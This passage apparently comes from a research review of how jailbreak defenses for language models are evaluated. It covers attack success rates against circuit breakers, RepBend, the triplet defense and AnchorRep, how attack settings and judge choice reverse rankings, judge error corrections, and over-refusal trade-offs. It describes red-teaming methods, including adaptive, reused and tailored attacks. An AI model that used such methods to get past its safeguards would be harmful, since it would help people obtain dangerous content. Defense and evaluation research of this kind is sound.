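The same attack also reached 100% on undefended versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and an older Mistral model. Zou and colleagues defended two other models, but Simko and colleagues later reached 100% on undefended versions of both, using their own embedding attacks and the HarmBench judge. An attack that always succeeds, with or without a defense, can't show whether the defense helps or which of two defenses is better. The result does show that some input can still produce the harmful behavior after training with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler recommend such attacks as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

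*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 defenses with ordinary text, so a company that keeps its weights private has less reason to dismiss its results than those of embedding attacks. Against circuit breakers, the team used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write attack prompts, scoring each prompt by how the target responded. This attack reached an ASR of 100% on HarmBench behaviors. The team exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defenses, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

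Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of tests, the team's automated search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated attack that fails is therefore weak evidence that people would fail too.

Their explanation for the failure of circuit breakers is less convincing than the result. They group the method with defenses that train on known attacks, and argue that such training doesn't carry over to new ones. But Zou and colleagues trained on plain harmful requests and answers so that the defense would not depend on particular attacks. They hypothesized that disrupting the representation behind a harmful answer would stop even unforeseen attacks, and the 100% figure is evidence against this. At best, the training disrupted that representation for only some inputs.

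Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each one and followed that defense's original test procedure. RepBend and the triplet defense were not among the 12 defenses they tested. Comparing this 100% for circuit breakers with the 0% that Simko and colleagues measured for the triplet defense under REINFORCE-GCG would mostly show how much effort went into attacking each defense. Circuit breakers are the oldest of the three, and researchers have targeted them with attacks built specifically to break published defenses. The newer methods may look stronger partly because they have been targeted less.

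Detection defenses have the same problem. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests a detector that uses the model's representations. An attack designed to fool this detector raised the attack success rate (ASR) from a reported 0% to an average of 46%.

### Attack settings that reverse a ranking

Changing the settings of an existing attack can change which defense performs best. Simko and colleagues ran embedding attacks in six configurations, which differed in step size, starting text and stopping rule. The table gives the ASR in percent for each configuration on Llama 3 8B, using 41 behaviors and the StrongREJECT classifier. The triplet defense in the table is the version without hard negatives.

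| Configuration | Undefended | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 27 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 68 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 71 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| E | 24 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Most harmful result of the six | 90 | 29 | 39 | 12 |

Circuit breakers have a much lower ASR than RepBend in configuration C (2% compared with 20%), but a higher one in configuration A (12% compared with 2%). Each of these two defenses has the lower ASR in three of the six configurations. Circuit breakers also do better than the triplet defense in C and D, though only by three behaviors and one behavior, respectively. Some of these gaps could be chance, but readers of a paper that reported a single configuration could not tell how much the ranking varies.

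A configuration's success on the undefended model poorly predicted its success on the defended ones. Configuration F worked best on the undefended model, with a 73% success rate, but worst on the defended models, where it succeeded once against RepBend and never against the other two. Configuration E worked worst on the undefended model but was among the three most successful against circuit breakers. A team that tuned its attack on the undefended model would have picked F and concluded that all three defenses were nearly unbreakable. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in image classification, where developers reused attacks that had worked on other targets.

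The configurations also succeed on different behaviors. Against circuit breakers, the six configurations succeeded 17 times across 12 behaviors, but none succeeded on more than five of them. Against RepBend, the best configuration succeeded on eight of the 16 behaviors that the six exposed together. For their main comparison, Simko and colleagues took the most harmful result for each behavior. This is much closer to what a determined attacker would do, and it is fairer because each defense is judged by its worst results against the same six configurations.

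A stronger attack can increase a reported gain. With ordinary GCG and the HarmBench judge, circuit breakers and RepBend both had an ASR of 2.9%, so a better defense could improve on them by at most 2.9 points. The triplet defense without hard negatives had an ASR of 0% under both GCG and the stronger REINFORCE-GCG, but its lead over circuit breakers grew from about 3 points under GCG to nearly 14 under REINFORCE-GCG. Differences between defenses can be hard to detect when an attack is too weak, as GCG was here, or too strong, as the 20-answer embedding attack was.

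However, Simko and colleagues ran both attacks in their base configurations, without adapting them to any defense. The 0% could mean that the triplet defense resists this kind of attack, or that the settings happened not to suit the triplet-defended model, just as F did not suit any of the defended models.

### Attacks from other models and attacks on the defended one

Most AnchorRep results use GCG prompts transferred from other models, but Wertheizer and colleagues also optimized 100 GCG prompts directly on each defended model. The table compares ASR, in percent, for the two kinds of attack. The rival defenses, including the unlearning method RMU, are versions the team retrained.

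| Defense | Llama 3, transferred | Llama 3, direct | Mistral, transferred | Mistral, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| RepBend | 1.0 | 4 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Triplet | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| RMU | 1.0 | 4 | 33.9 | 73 |
| AnchorRep | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Direct access raised the ASR most for RMU on Mistral, from 34% to 73%. For the other defenses, it added at most a few points. Taken alone, this would suggest that AnchorRep protects a model about equally well whether or not the attacker has the weights.

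The low ASR on Llama 3, however, reflects the model's own resistance to GCG rather than any effect of AnchorRep. In a separate comparison with the undefended models, AnchorRep didn't change the ASR of direct GCG attacks on Llama 3, but it lowered the ASR on Mistral by 36 points.

Switching to a different attack changed the results far more than switching from transferred to direct GCG. TAP has a language model develop several rewordings of a request and keep the most promising ones. On Llama 3, TAP succeeded 42% of the time against AnchorRep and 50% without a defense. On Mistral, AnchorRep lowered the ASR by 74 points under AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, but did not lower it under TAP.

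Wertheizer and colleagues say that TAP changes the meaning of a request, so it can avoid the part of the representation space that the defense alters. This may be true, but PAIR also uses a language model to rewrite the request, and the defense still lowered PAIR's ASR on Llama 3 by 50 points. The number of rewordings each attack tries could matter as much as the kind of change it makes. Running PAIR and TAP with the same number of rewordings would help separate the two explanations.

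TAP needs no access to the weights, so any customer who can send prompts to a model could run it. AnchorRep mainly addresses attackers who lack the weights and also don't query the defended model while preparing the prompt. That includes someone who prepares a jailbreak in advance and tries it on many services, but not someone who keeps rewording a request until one version works.

Wertheizer and colleagues optimized their direct attacks on the defended weights and call them adaptive, but all five are general-purpose attacks, and none has an objective designed around how AnchorRep works. Nasr and colleagues criticize this practice in their review of jailbreak defenses, saying that researchers usually run attacks from earlier work, such as GCG, unchanged. An attack tailored to AnchorRep might, for example, reward answers with usable content, since the defended model often appears to comply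 but gives nothing useful. Until someone tries such attacks, the low figures for direct attacks are weak evidence of robustness.

### Whether a higher cost counts as a gain

Researchers disagree about whether a defense has achieved anything if it raises the compute needed for a jailbreak from one GPU-minute to ten GPU-hours but the attack still succeeds.

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defense works, rather than how hard it is to break, and they give the attacker ample compute. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day doesn't offer real security. They do accept a defense that is breakable in principle if breaking it takes more computation than current technology can provide, as with good encryption. Increasing the attack time from one minute to ten hours falls far short of that.

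There are two good reasons for this strict view. First, attacks improve, so an attack that takes a lot of compute today may take less later. The better optimizer and starting point raised the ASR against circuit breakers on Llama 3 from 9.6% to 51.7% without any additional compute. Second, an attacker can often reuse a success. When Wertheizer and colleagues added GCG suffixes they had optimized for one request to unrelated requests, the suffixes worked 51.3% of the time on undefended Mistral. After one search, an attacker could thus expect about 51 more successes from the next 100 requests, using only the compute for 100 ordinary replies. Counting a full search for every success would greatly overstate the compute the attacker needs.

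The opposing view is based on the fact that most attackers have limited time, money and skill. If each try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost per success is $c/p$. Lowering $p$ from 10% to 1% raises that average tenfold, although someone who can afford a few hundred tries will still almost certainly succeed. A company can also suspend accounts that send hundreds of suspicious prompts. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

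Derya and Sunar propose their own detector as a replacement for JBShield, and they report attack compute alongside ASR. Their strongest attack on the detector reached an ASR of 7% and used 13 times as much compute. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting the 7% alone. But they built both the detector and the attack, and their own work on JBShield had shown how much an outside attack can change the result.

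Defenses can also make attack suffixes harder to reuse. With AnchorRep in place, suffixes made for one request worked on unrelated ones only 1.8% of the time. If suffixes optimized on the defended model are equally hard to reuse, the attacker needs a new search for almost every request. AnchorRep could then greatly increase the total effort needed for misuse, even if each search eventually succeeded. A test that records only whether each search succeeds would not measure this benefit.

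The more useful view depends on what the defense is for. Someone who wants a single piece of dangerous information may be willing to pay for ten GPU-hours, so a moderate increase in cost does little to prevent the worst outcomes. The same increase could stop most people who would otherwise ask a chatbot for help with ordinary fraud. The provider of an open model can't suspend users, and anyone who finds a reusable jailbreak can publish it for others.

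Measuring how much effort a defense adds to an attack is also difficult. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, points out that it is hard to tell whether a defense has made a model more robust or only made attacks harder. A defense that degrades the gradients may greatly increase the compute GCG needs but leave rewording a request as easy as before. The relevant measure is therefore the effort required by the easiest attack that works.

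Athalye and colleagues proposed treating it as a warning sign when gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, but this sign is less helpful for language models. TAP, which is gradient-free, beats the gradient-based GCG by a wide margin on Llama 3 protected by AnchorRep, but it also does so on undefended Llama 3. The gap reflects GCG's weakness on this model, whatever the defense does to the gradients.

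### Measuring success at every budget

Both views can be tested with one graph, which plots the ASR against the compute an attacker may spend on each behavior. For behavior $i$, let $c_i$ be the smallest amount of compute with which any of the tested attacks succeeded, and let it be infinite if none did. With $n$ behaviors, the ASR at budget $C$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : c_i \le C\,\}\bigr|$$

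The success-rate curve can only rise as the attack budget grows. If the attack never succeeds on some behaviors, the curve stays below 100%, whereas an average budget per success would be infinite or meaningless.

An invented example shows how to read it. The table gives the ASR in percent at four budgets.

| GPU-minutes per behavior | Undefended | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
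| 10 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 95 | 60 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 30 |

Someone who takes the strict view compares the curves at the largest compute budget a serious attacker could use. If that is 1,000 GPU-minutes, or about 17 GPU-hours, defense A has failed, while B still blocks 70% of the behaviors. Someone who values making attacks require more compute picks a success rate and compares the compute needed to reach it. Compared with the undefended model, A multiplies the compute needed to reach 20%, 60% or 95% by ten. B multiplies the compute needed to reach 20% by less than ten, but no tested budget reaches 60% against it.

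A would rank first in a paper that tested only at 1 or 10 GPU-minutes, and B would rank first in one that tested only at 100 or 1,000. The curve shows that each ranking would be correct for the budgets tested. It also has to include the undefended model so that readers can tell whether the defense has changed the curve.

The flat part of B's curve could mean that the remaining behaviors are out of reach, or that the attack got stuck. Croce and Hein give an example of a stuck attack from image classification, where they plotted robust accuracy against the number of attack steps, up to 1,000. The standard attack tended to level off early at whatever step size they chose, while their own attack, which adjusts its step size as it goes, kept finding more errors. A flat curve from one attack is therefore not enough to establish a limit, and evaluators should run a second attack of a different kind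 from the same starting budget.

Their graphs also show why each budget needs its own run. The attack's search is scheduled according to the total number of steps, so with a larger budget it explores for longer before focusing on a promising area. This slows its early progress but leads to a better final result. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run would therefore underestimate what an attacker with only 100 steps could do.

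The unit on the horizontal axis matters when attacks use different kinds of resources. GCG uses far more passes through the model than PAIR, but PAIR also has to run a second language model, and human attackers use hours of work instead of GPU time. Converting these resources to money is rough but puts all the attacks on one scale. The work of designing a tailored attack should appear separately, because the attacker does it once and can then use the attack on any number of behaviors.

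The six embedding configurations already give two points on such a curve for Llama 3. The first is the average ASR with one run per behavior, and the second is the ASR when the attacker makes all six runs and keeps the most harmful result. The figures are percentages, scored with the StrongREJECT classifier. The two points are only a rough guide to compute, because a run can stop early.

| Defense | One run | Six runs |
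|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.3 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 6.9 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 8.5 | 39.0 |
| Triplet, without hard negatives | 2.4 | 12.2 |

One run against the undefended model succeeds 53% of the time, and six runs against any of the three defenses succeed less often than that. An attacker would therefore need more than six times as many runs to match the undefended rate, so all three defenses make this attack harder. With the HarmBench judge, the increase in runs needed against circuit breakers appears much smaller. One run against the undefended model succeeds 77% of the time on average, and six runs against circuit breakers succeed 90% of the time.

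The curves for the defended models also show no sign of flattening. Six times as many runs produced between four and five times as many successes, so most successful runs succeeded on a behavior the others had missed. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more configurations and more attempts could lead to high success rates against their own defense too. More runs of the same attack would be enough to show how high those rates would go and whether the triplet defense would keep its lead.

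## How the choice of judge changes the results

When Simko and colleagues ran embedding attacks on the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B, the attacks succeeded on 37 of 41 behaviors according to the HarmBench judge and on 12 according to StrongREJECT. Because the model, behaviors and attacks were the same in both counts, the difference of 61 percentage points is due entirely to the choice of judge. That difference is larger than the gap between any two defenses in the paper.

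### What each judge looks for

The HarmBench judge takes the behavior and the model's answer as input and outputs yes or no. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reproduces its instructions. An answer counts only if it is an "unambiguous and non-minimal" instance of the behavior, which excludes vague or very short attempts. Merely discussing the behavior doesn't count, and a request for a program requires actual code.

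An answer that opens with "Sure, here is a guide" and then turns into nonsense should fail these rules. But the judge is a fine-tuned model and may not follow all of them. Simko and colleagues suspect that its verdict often depends on the opening words, even when the rest is incoherent. This is plausible, but they don't report a test of it, such as having the judge score the openings alone. The judge can make mistakes on unfamiliar text. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), it marked harmless answers to reading-comprehension questions as harmful, including one about a quarterback's rating.

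StrongREJECT gives every refusal a score of 0. Its rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full, also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request or nothing specific that would help. Other answers are rated from 1 to 5 on how specific they are and again on how convincing they are, and the ratings are then rescaled. Two ratings of 3 give a score of exactly 0.5, so the ratings must add up to at least 7 for an answer to score above the usual threshold of 0.5. Simko and colleagues used a fine-tuned scorer with 2 billion parameters that estimates the score directly.

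Representation-level defenses produce the kind of answer on which these judges disagree. Zou and colleagues report that a defended model under attack commonly starts a harmful answer but switches to meaningless text before revealing anything dangerous. Simko and colleagues similarly report that, in REINFORCE-GCG attacks on circuit breakers, answers that the HarmBench judge counted as successes often began to stutter later, which made most of them unusable.

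StrongREJECT may also score AnchorRep's hollow compliance highly, because a fluent description of a device that does not exist can be both specific and convincing. A judge that handles gibberish well can therefore still misjudge another defense's output.

### One set of attacks, two rankings

The table shows the results from both judges for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns of figures are ASRs in percent, and the last is the average StrongREJECT score on a scale of 0 to 100.

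| Attack | Defense | HarmBench ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE-GCG | None | 52.5 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Circuit breakers | 13.75 | 3.75 | 9.5 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | RepBend | 11.25 | 6.25 | 11.3 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Triplet | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Triplet with hard negatives | 3.75 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| GCG | None | 31.25 | 18.75 | 23.7 |
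| GCG | Circuit breakers | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GCG | RepBend | 2.9 | 0 | 1.7 |
| GCG | Triplet | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| GCG | Triplet with hard negatives | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Embedding | None | 100 | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| Embedding | Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 | 30.6 |
| Embedding | RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Embedding | Triplet | 65.9 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| Embedding | Triplet with hard negatives | 75.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 |

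Under embedding attacks, RepBend beats circuit breakers by 17 points with the HarmBench judge but loses by 10 points with StrongREJECT. The order also reverses under REINFORCE-GCG, though by only two behaviors in each direction. The 0.5 threshold doesn't cause these reversals, because the average scores, which don't use a threshold, also favor circuit breakers under both attacks. Under embedding attacks, hard negatives also make the triplet defense look worse with the HarmBench judge but better with StrongREJECT.

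The two judges disagree much more on defended models. Under embedding attacks on the undefended model, the HarmBench judge counts successes on 4 more behaviors than StrongREJECT does. The difference is 14 for RepBend, 25 for circuit breakers, 22 for the triplet defense and 29 for the version with hard negatives. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because when the team keeps the most harmful of six results, almost every behavior counts as a success on the undefended model under either judge.

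Single runs mostly avoid that ceiling. Averaged over the six attack configurations, StrongREJECT counted 69% as many successes as the HarmBench judge on the undefended model. The figure was 35% for RepBend, 18% for circuit breakers, 10% for the triplet defense and 2% for its version with hard negatives. Something about the defended models' answers makes the two judges disagree more, and by different amounts for different defenses, so using the same judge for every defense doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

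StrongREJECT is probably closer to what most readers mean by a successful jailbreak, because gibberish doesn't help an attacker. But the HarmBench verdicts are also informative, because a model that starts to comply has failed to refuse, and a slightly better attack might keep it coherent for longer. Simko and colleagues don't report human labels for these answers, so we don't know which ranking people would agree with.

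### The triplet defense's headline gains

The triplet defense's two headline gains come from different judges and different versions of the defense. The drop from 29% to 5% was measured with StrongREJECT, and the drop from 14% to 0% with the HarmBench judge. Each row of the next table uses a single judge and a single version, and gives the ASR in percent for circuit breakers and then for the triplet defense.

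| Version and judge | Embedding attacks | REINFORCE-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Without hard negatives, HarmBench | 90.2 → 65.9 | 13.75 → 0 |
| Without hard negatives, StrongREJECT | 29.3 → 12.2 | 3.75 → 0 |
| With hard negatives, HarmBench | 90.2 → 75.6 | 13.75 → 3.75 |
| With hard negatives, StrongREJECT | 29.3 → 4.9 | 3.75 → 2.5 |

The triplet defense has a lower ASR than circuit breakers in all eight comparisons, so on Llama 3 the choice of judge affects the size of the gain but not its direction. With StrongREJECT and hard negatives, the gain under REINFORCE-GCG is a drop from three successes to two out of 80 behaviors.

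It also matters whether the gain is reported in absolute or relative terms. Under embedding attacks, the drops from 90.2% to 65.9% and from 29.3% to 4.9% are both 10 behaviors out of 41, but the first is a relative reduction of 27% and the second is 83%. A reader who saw only the first drop would conclude that the defense usually fails against these attacks, while one who saw only the second might think it nearly solves the problem.

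### From the true success rate to the reported one

A simple formula shows how a judge's mistakes affect a comparison. Let $\theta$ be the true ASR, with one answer per behavior. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. A share $\theta$ of the answers is harmful, and the judge's correct detections make up $s\theta$ of all answers. The remaining $1-\theta$ are harmless, and its false alarms add $f(1-\theta)$. The reported ASR is therefore

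$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Suppose two defenses both have a true ASR of 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its false-positive rate is 5% on the first defense's answers and 40% on the second's, perhaps because the second defense often produces a compliant opening followed by nonsense. The reported rates are

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 14\%$$

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.90 = 45.5\%$$

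A paper would report a lead of more than 31 points for the first defense, although the two are equally safe.

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both defenses, the reported difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one. The ranking is correct as long as the judge is better than chance, but the gap looks smaller than it is. Unequal error rates are a bigger problem because they can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one.

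The figures from Simko and colleagues suggest that false-positive rates can differ this much between defenses. If StrongREJECT's verdicts under embedding attacks were all correct, the HarmBench judge would have wrongly counted at least 25 of the 29 failed behaviors (86%) for circuit breakers and at least 14 of 25 (56%) for RepBend. That difference would be enough to reverse the ranking.

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a correction:

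$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. To use it, a team has people label a sample of answers, estimates $s$ and $f$ from those labels, and uses the formula to convert the reported ASR into an estimate of the true ASR. For the second defense, it gives $(0.455-0.40)/(0.95-0.40) = 10\%$.

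The correction works poorly when $f$ is large, because dividing by $s-f$ magnifies any error. If the team estimated the second defense's false-positive rate at 35% instead of 40%, the corrected ASR would be 17.5%. At 45%, it would be 1%. The same five-point errors would put the first defense's corrected ASR between about 5% and 15%. A defense whose outputs the judge often misclassifies therefore needs more human labels than one that simply refuses.

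### Twenty chances for a false alarm

Many attacks produce several answers per behavior and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $K$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 20 harmless answers is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A defense that never gave a harmful answer would then have a reported ASR of 64%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even at a 1% rate, 50 answers per behavior would produce a false alarm for 39.5% of behaviors.

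The 100% success rate that Schwinn and Geisler reported against circuit breakers came from a test of this kind, with 20 answers per behavior and the HarmBench judge. They checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found one false positive. Several other answers to the same request were real successes, so this mistake didn't change the result. They also found three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had marked harmless. They concluded that the judge probably didn't overestimate the ASR.

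If the 20 checked verdicts were all positive, one mistake in 20 is an error rate among flagged answers, whereas $f$ is a rate among harmless answers, so the mistake doesn't imply a false-alarm rate of 64%. If every behavior had just one flagged answer, and each flagged answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, the corrected ASR would still be about 95%. With several flagged answers per behavior, it would normally be higher.

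A random sample of flagged answers comes mostly from behaviors with many flagged answers. A sample of 20 may therefore include hardly any from behaviors with only one or two, which are the most likely to be false successes. The 20 answers to each request also come from successive stages of the same attack, five steps apart, so they probably resemble each other. If the judge misclassifies one, it may misclassify the others in the same way.

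This dependence reduces the compounding, because 20 similar answers give the judge fewer than 20 separate chances to make a mistake. If the answers were all identical, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%. But the dependence also makes several flagged answers weaker evidence that the judge is right, since they may all reflect the same mistake.

Judge error is thus unlikely to account for most of the 100% figure under HarmBench's standard, which counts a clear attempt as a success. The figure could be considerably lower with StrongREJECT. In Simko and colleagues' embedding attacks on the same defense, about two-thirds of the behaviors that the HarmBench judge classified as successes did not count as successes with StrongREJECT.

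Other evidence also suggests that repeated sampling finds many real failures. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Some came from runs with a single answer per request. The others came from runs with many answers where StrongREJECT had flagged only one, since these were the most likely to be false positives. False positives often affected results less with repeated sampling than with single answers, because most successful runs with repeated sampling contained several harmful answers.

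In a related test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and collected 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, the ASR had been 0%. With 100, it was 50% when a language model graded the answers using the StrongREJECT rubric, and about 42% in an informal check by hand, so most of the increase seems real. But keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 100%. Some of the answers it counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

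### How often judges disagree with people

Four studies from 2026 examined judges more broadly. None tested the defenses compared here, so their error rates show how judges can err, but not how to correct a particular result.

Leo Schwinn and another group of colleagues carried out the largest of these audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They used 100 HarmBench behaviors to test five attack methods, including plain requests, on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. As with HarmBench, an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

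The labelers saw only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. They rated 1,437 of these (about 22%) as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) One likely reason for the low share of harmful answers is Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags four in 1,000, only a fifth of the flagged answers will be harmful, even though the judge is almost always right.

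The team then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge's accuracy, for example, ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests to 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes gave the same wrong verdict.

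The title overstates what this means for an ordinary evaluation. StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in the test, so the sample left out most clear refusals, which are easy to classify. Still, a reported ASR is based on flagged answers, so errors on them matter a great deal. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. The team notes that circuit breakers, which it didn't test, may be even harder to judge because their output is incoherent.

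*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used a more typical mixture of answers, the 596 in HarmBench's own validation set, each labeled by three people. It compared the majority verdicts of these people with those of the HarmBench judge and of three small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the ASR each judge would report for the same answers.

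| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench judge | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The HarmBench judge came closest to the human figure, though its developers had built this set to validate it. Two of the three general-purpose models missed so many harmful answers that they would have made an unsafe model look safe. Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better wording might help. Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the three general-purpose models' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench judge's. Such judges would be a poor choice for testing a defense that teaches a model to open with a refusal, because they could miss harmful text that follows it.

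Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not false negatives, and it works only if the precision was measured on the same kind of answers. Gao's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16% for the HarmBench judge. With Gao's error rates, a defense with a true ASR of 10% would have a reported ASR of about 24%, and only 40% of the flagged answers would be harmful. Multiplying by the published precision of 83.5% would give 20%, twice the true rate.

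The full correction formula also fails when the error rates come from another study. Circuit breakers had an ASR of 2.9% under GCG, according to the HarmBench judge. Using Gao's sensitivity and false-positive rate, the corrected ASR would be an impossible −16%. The judge must make far fewer mistakes on these answers than on Gao's, probably because most are plain refusals. Teams therefore need human labels for each combination of defense and attack whose ASR they want to correct.

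*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) is more favorable to judges. It tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled answers. On the first set, of 400 answers, the HarmBench judge agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. However, the same researchers created JADES and that set, so both may reflect the same idea of what counts as a successful jailbreak.

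The second set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, and StrongREJECT's accuracy was 93.0%. Only 73 of the answers were successful jailbreaks, so labeling every answer "harmless" would already have been 78% accurate. Mu also ran StrongREJECT as a rubric on a larger language model, while Simko and colleagues used the small fine-tuned scorer, so the 93% doesn't measure how accurate that scorer's verdicts were.

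Nguyen and colleagues showed in October that a crude judge can badly distort a ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests. One attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to keyword matching but in only 4 according to the StrongREJECT rubric, which moved it from first place to last. Of 50 final answers the team checked from one model, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

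Keyword matching would be especially unfair to circuit breakers, which can make a model produce gibberish. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so it would count as a successful attack. A defense that makes the model refuse politely would look much safer, even if the attacker got nothing useful from either model. The team hadn't checked the accuracy of this study's rubric judge on a labeled sample, but when they informally checked the repeated requests by hand, their results agreed fairly well with the judge's.

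### Checking answers by hand

Some teams try to avoid these errors by changing the labels available to the judge. For *NeuroArmor* (2026), another representation-level defense, GPT-4 assigned each answer one of six labels, including one for degenerate output, and only answers with usable harmful content counted as successes. The paper also reports a manual review of all 2,416 test examples. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) instead filters out some answers, such as those of 50 words or fewer and those that mostly repeat the request. A length filter would catch empty replies but not a long stretch of gibberish.

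When Wertheizer and colleagues manually checked AnchorRep, they overturned a jailbreak verdict if the answer addressed the request only superficially and contained nothing an attacker could act on. They say they checked the apparent jailbreaks of all defended models, and their main results give ASRs after this check for both AnchorRep and the retrained rival defenses.

Even so, the same rule can be easier to apply to one defense than to another. Most people will agree that a string of random syllables is useless, but deciding whether a fluent answer contains anything an attacker could use takes more judgment and sometimes expert knowledge. AnchorRep often produces such answers, so its ASR depends more on the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers who know which model wrote an answer may also favor their own method, even unintentionally.

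Wertheizer and colleagues describe the manual check as covering jailbreaks of defended models. If undefended Mistral's answers didn't get the same check, its ASR of 36% could include empty answers that the reviewers would have removed for AnchorRep, and part of the drop to 1.1% with AnchorRep would come from the check. The check is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because about 97% of the undefended model's flagged answers would have to be false alarms.

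The ranking of the trained defenses is less certain. Apart from RMU on Mistral, all of them had ASRs between 0% and 1.9% on 1,900 transferred attacks per model. Changing 19 verdicts would move an ASR by one percentage point, so slightly stricter reviewers could have ranked the defenses differently.

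## Over-refusal and broken output as hidden costs

To test which parts of AnchorRep's loss matter, Wertheizer and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B without the KL term, which keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's. No attack succeeded against this model, but it also refused every harmless prompt in both of their over-refusal tests. In another variant, with the CKA push at about a quarter of its usual strength, no attack succeeded and the model refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts in the main test. The final version refused 26% of those prompts, and about 1% of transferred attacks succeeded against it, so a comparison of ASRs alone would rank it below the two useless variants.

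### Moving along a trade-off

A defended model behaves somewhat like a detector. Suppose it gives each request a score $s$ for how harmful the request looks, and refuses if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. It can make two kinds of error:

$$\text{over-refusal}(\tau) = P(s > \tau \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = P(s \le \tau \mid \text{attack})$$

Lowering the threshold reduces the ASR and increases over-refusal without making the detector better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Plotting ASR against over-refusal for every possible threshold gives a falling curve, which runs from a model that refuses nothing and stops no attacks to one that refuses everything and stops them all. A better detector has a lower curve, whereas a stricter threshold is only a point further right on the same curve.

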